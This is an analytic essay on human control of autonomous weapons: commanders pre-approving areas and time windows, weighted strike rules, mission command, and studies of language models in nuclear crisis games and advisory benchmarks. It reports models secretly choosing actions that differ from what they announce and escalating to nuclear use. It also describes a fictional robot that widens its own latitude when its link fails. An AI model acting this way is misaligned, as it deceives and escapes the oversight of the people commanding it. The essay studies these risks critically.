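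A treaty without inspections could still change what law-abiding governments buy, what their officers learn and what their companies may export. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and such lasers have not become common in war. But armies had other ways to do what those lasers did, whereas a drone that keeps working when its signals are jammed meets an urgent need. Bangladesh's delegate told the group that states give up weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them. A government that suspects its enemy of cheating will find it hard to believe that giving up these weapons makes it safer, and Ukraine's retreat from the mine ban suggests that such a government might abandon the treaty.

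## Proposals to move human control from the single strike to the area and the mission

The Geneva draft asks states to limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration, but does not specify how a commander should set those limits. Under a method Michael Carey proposed in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, commanders would decide beforehand what machines may do in each part of the battlefield, and for how long, instead of approving each attack.

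Carey starts with the program, his term for all the instructions a weapon receives before it attacks. The program covers the target classes, the rules for attacking them and how much the machine may decide by itself. Officers on Aegis warships already choose between such programs. But a ship moves slowly and mostly defends itself, while a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight. A program cautious enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground, and nobody can change the program in flight once jamming has cut the link.

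He therefore adds a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify each cell by risk and set a temporary ceiling on autonomy there. Testers would give each weapon a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out each program. The crew would load the ratings and the map before launch. The drone would then change its behavior whenever it entered a new cell or its clock reached a set time, without needing a message.

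Tying a weapon's rating to a place makes statistical sense because test results that justify an attack in one area can rule it out in another. Suppose that in tests a drone detects 95 percent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 percent of farm vehicles for launchers. In an area with 20 launchers and 20 farm vehicles, about 1 percent of the objects it marks as launchers would be farm vehicles. In an area with one launcher and 200 farm vehicles, it would mark about one launcher and two farm vehicles, so about two-thirds of its targets would be wrong.

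### Kill boxes and no-fire areas

Carey presents the map as an extension of measures that armies already use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), an American manual on coordinating artillery, aircraft and other weapons, describes a kill box as a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace with a starting time and a duration. Forces may attack ground targets inside it without further coordination with the commander who set it up. A no-fire area bars both weapons and their effects, so a bomb that lands outside can break the rule if its fragments fly in. The headquarters that set up the area can still approve particular missions there.

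*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that planners drew the first kill boxes in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft used them to attack enemy ground forces and mobile targets, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center (2008), which writes shared procedures for the American services.

The kill box is a weaker precedent than Carey suggests. The manual states that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". A pilot in a kill box can attack without consulting another headquarters, but still has to look at the vehicle below and decide whether it is a lawful target. In Carey's low-risk cells, software would do that instead. The declared minefield, which he also mentions, is a closer precedent, but few people would consider it a good example of human judgment.

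Kill boxes have also been hard to run. Fillman and DeFore report that the 2014 and 2018 editions of the American kill box manual contained instructions that the services' digital systems could not execute, because nobody had tested them on the equipment in use. The services tested a workable standard in December 2021, but staff still had to track the status of each box by hand. At the start of past large campaigns, headquarters sometimes issued 12 updates a day to the order that governs the airspace. Updates to Carey's map might have to reach thousands of cheap drones just as often, and a drone carrying an old version could treat a village as empty after its people had returned.

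### A field, a village and a hospital

Suppose a crew launches a drone at 14:00 toward a field ten kilometers away, with a village on one side and a hospital on the other. Testers have certified the drone to attack rocket launchers by itself in open country but not among buildings. A commander could set these ceilings:

| Area | Classification | With a working link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
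| Field, 14:00 to 14:30 | Low risk, with no civilians or friendly troops found | Attacks rocket launchers by itself | Attacks rocket launchers by itself |
| Village | High risk | Attacks only a target that a person approves | Holds fire |
| Hospital | Highest risk | Attacks only while a person steers it | Holds fire |
| Field after 14:30 | Permission expired | Attacks only a target that a person approves | Holds fire |

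Carey would allow more than this near the hospital, where a weapon with a high enough rating could choose targets by itself. That is hard to defend, because a hospital loses its legal protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and then normally only after a warning has been ignored. A drone's camera is a poor way to establish either condition. A commander could instead draw a no-fire area around the hospital.

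When a time window expires, Carey wants the weapon to drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. A drone without a link must then hold fire. Any strike must also land before the deadline. If the window closes at 14:30:00 and the final approach takes 20 seconds, the drone has to begin it by 14:29:40 or wait for another permission. It also needs enough battery left to reach a place where it can land or disarm itself.

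A small onboard clock is accurate enough for this, but position is harder. A drone that navigates without satellites estimates its location from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies:

position error = drift rate × distance flown

With a drift of 1 percent, the error after ten kilometers is 100 meters. The drone might calculate that it is over the edge of the field when it is over the first houses. If the field is one kilometer square, the commander has to move each border inward by 100 meters, which leaves a square 800 meters on each side, or 64 percent of the area. If 100 meters is only the typical error, some drones will stray further, and a margin of 200 meters would leave 36 percent. At a drift of 5 percent, the margin would be 500 meters and nothing would remain. The hospital's border has to move outward by the same margin, plus the distance fragments travel.

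Carey would make drift part of the certification, so that a drone could not operate autonomously in a given cell if its position was too uncertain. The borders must also apply to the point of impact. A drone over the field can detect a launcher parked in the village street, and a launcher it is pursuing may drive into the village during the final approach. The software has to keep estimating the target's location and break off the attack at the border, which an ordinary tracker would not do.

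If the drone has no communications link when it destroys a launcher in the field at 14:20, the last human decision was the order to send the drone out under that permission. The commander knew what reconnaissance had shown of the field and how the drone had performed in tests, but knew nothing about that launcher. Nobody could have stopped the attack, although the drone's permission to attack again would have ended ten minutes later.

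### Weights that a commander sets

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also proposes that commanders decide in advance, but by setting numbers. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land in line with the Geneva Conventions. He writes in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a June 2026 talk, that progress in AI has changed his mind.

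Omand argues that an officer who approves a strike trades off military effect against civilian harm, and confidence in the identification against the need to act quickly. A machine could make the same trade-offs using weights assigned by a commander, and log them for investigators to examine afterward. If the machine made a mistake, "the commander who set the weights" would be accountable.

A very simple version of such a rule would be to attack only if

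chance that the target is real × military value > weight × expected civilian deaths

If a rocket launcher is worth 10 points and the software identifies it with 90 percent confidence, its expected value is 9 points. If the commander has set a weight of 20 points for each expected civilian death, the machine attacks only when the expected number of deaths is below 0.45. With a weight of 10, the limit is 0.9. Halving the weight doubles the harm the commander accepts, and anyone who reads the log can see that. Omand points out that an officer who decides in three seconds under fire leaves no comparable record.

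Many commanders would hate to sign such a number, and the campaign group Article 36 says no one can state in advance where an attack becomes disproportionate. But armies have already required a higher command to approve strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Writing the trade-off down may be uncomfortable mainly because it makes visible a choice that someone was already making.

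A more serious problem is that some legal rules allow no trade-offs. Nobody may attack a surrendering soldier, however useful his death would be, yet a high enough military value can outweigh any finite weight placed on sparing him. The machine would therefore need absolute prohibitions as well as weights. The log would also record the software's estimate of 0.3 civilian deaths without showing whether that estimate was reliable. Omand accepts that his approach keeps "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision".

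### Replacing control with command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the demand for meaningful human control with a demand for command. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, but let them decide how. They argue that requiring constant oversight gives the enemy a radio link to attack and loses the advantage of the machine's speed. But they use "control" to mean direct oversight by a person who can intervene, which means that much of their case is against constant supervision rather than human control in a broader sense.

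The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional ground robot that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route will add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The robot slows down to raise less dust and reports the change, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The robot tries to message the commander, but the message fails, and the robot takes the detour without waiting. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

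Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and it makes sense for an evacuation. The robot exceeded its limit by little more than a minute on an hour-long journey, and waiting could have killed the soldier. But the robot expanded its own freedom to act when the link failed, whereas Carey's drone would have less freedom once its permission ran out. A weapon that behaved like the robot could cross into the village when nobody could object. If armies adopt this approach for weapons, commanders will have to specify which limits a weapon may break, such as speed, and which it may not, such as borders and target classes.

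Mission command also depends on subordinates who answer for their choices. The paper would handle accountability through the whole military unit, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That is true, but when many people are in the chain, each can blame the others, which is one way a responsibility gap arises. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured what it would mean for a machine to understand a commander's intent. The fictional robot reads its orders back correctly, as a soldier would, but repeating an order is much easier than applying it to a situation the commander did not foresee.

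The Cipher Brief makes a more modest proposal that armies could adopt now. For each type of mission, they would write a short statement of whether people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and what trade-offs this involves in speed, survival and the risk of escalation. For drone defense over a city, the statement might put people on the loop and accept a small risk to friendly aircraft. For a long-range strike on a depot, it might require a person to approve the particular target and accept that some targets will move before anyone approves the strike.

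Such statements would be more honest than a promise that a person approves every shot, and a parliament could question them. But mission types are crude categories. "Long-range strike" covers attacks on both a radar on an empty plain and a warehouse in a city, so the statement would need something like Carey's map to distinguish them.

### What goes wrong after someone draws the map

Civilians move after the commander classifies the field. If one civilian enters it every two hours on average, the chance that someone enters during the half-hour window is about 22 percent. If the last reconnaissance took place half an hour before the window opened, the chance that someone enters between the reconnaissance and the end of the window is about 39 percent.

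Looking later and allowing less time would reduce the chance that someone enters the field after the last look, but not eliminate it. A drone flying at 25 meters a second needs almost seven minutes to cover ten kilometers, so even if it launches immediately after the last look and searches for only five minutes, the chance is still about 9 percent. A better reply to the objection is that a person who enters the field is not necessarily in danger. A drone allowed to attack only rocket launchers would endanger someone walking along the far edge only if its software made a bizarre mistake, whereas one allowed to attack people could target that person next.

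Commanders may also be too quick to classify areas as empty. An officer whose soldiers are dying has a strong reason to call a doubtful area empty, because that lets more drones attack. Carey replies that every cell would record who classified it, the weapon's rating, the time and an expiry. Investigators could then check whether the classification was correct and the certification honest. The record would help only if someone investigates, and when a drone without a link kills a farmer behind enemy lines, the army that sent it may never find out. A second officer who does not answer to the commander could check a random sample of cells against later images, including cells that have drawn no complaints.

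The workload could undermine the judgment Carey wants to preserve. If a brigade's map covers 250 square kilometers in cells of one square kilometer, and the staff reclassify every cell every two hours, they would make 3,000 classifications a day, which would take 200 staff hours at four minutes each. Cells five kilometers on a side would require only 120 classifications and eight staff hours a day, but most areas that large would contain a farm or a village. The commander would then have to restrict the whole cell or ignore the people in it.

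Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people make the final decision. But an officer approving 3,000 cells that software has already classified would be in much the same position as one approving a list of targets. Moving the decision from the strike to the area helps only if there are few enough areas for someone to think about each one.

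The most basic objection is that permission to attack within an area involves no judgment about any particular person. Carey can answer that approving a machine's choice in a few seconds also involves little judgment, and that gunners have always fired at places. This reply shows that hasty approval is worth little, but not that a general permission is as good as a careful look at the target.

How much human control is lost when a commander approves an area instead of each strike depends on what the drone may attack. A commander who lets it attack any rocket launcher in an empty field has made most of the important decisions before launch. That isn't possible if the drone may attack any soldier there, because nobody can know in advance which soldiers will be wounded or surrendering.

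### Whether strategy would stay human

All these proposals move the human decision to a higher level and assume that people will still make it. But automation is reaching higher levels too. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, write that battle management systems support 95 percent automation at the tactical level and 80 percent at the strategic level, although it is unclear what these percentages measure. They warn that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, which could corrupt the intelligence the systems produce.

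Researchers have begun to test how language models handle strategic choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew about the replacement.

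Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear weapons or beyond 12 times, Gemini 11 times and GPT-5.2 nine times. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the simulated accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

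GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. It reached nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It also went from losing every game against the other models to winning six of the eight. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. No people played the same games for comparison, and the models acted as leaders trying to win, not as advisers.

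In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations instead. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, such as one saying that the state's survival was at stake. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times by choosing from a fixed list, giving about 380,000 responses.

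In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies rather than bias.

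The two experiments seem to contradict each other partly because a game offers many chances to escalate. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is far below the 64 to 86 percent he found. An opponent who keeps escalating and a goal of winning probably explain much of the gap. A model that gives restrained answers to single questions may therefore give much more aggressive advice as a crisis develops. Both studies tested particular versions of models, and newer ones may behave differently.

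The answers were also unstable, with all five runs of the same crisis question agreeing only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would see a single recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

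### Choosing from what the software leaves in

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A president who chooses freely among three options would keep that promise even if software had written all three and selected the intelligence they were based on.

Suppose 1,000 reports reach a headquarters in a day and software passes on the 20 it ranks as most urgent, based on threat. A dozen reports that enemy units are withdrawing may all fall below the cutoff. The commander then sees only signs that the enemy is preparing to attack, and may decide to strike first. Every report on the screen could be accurate, so checking those reports for errors would not reveal the problem.

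A list of options can mislead in the same way. Payne's models could choose concessions but never did. If a model also left concessions out when drafting options for a president, the president would not get to consider them. Payne's experiment did not test this, but Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that a fixed list can hide a preferred answer. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had not allowed.

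Staff can guard against some of this. They can ask several models the same question repeatedly, changing the order of the options each time. An analyst can read a random sample of the reports that the software discarded. Officers can write their own options before they see the machine's, and include at least one that gives something up. None of these steps guarantees a good decision, since human advisers also filter information and favor their own plans. But a president can ask advisers from rival departments, while departments that use the same model may all repeat the same omission.

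These checks might take an hour or two, which many strategic decisions allow. People are most likely to skip them in a crisis with a deadline, which is also when GPT-5.2 became most aggressive.
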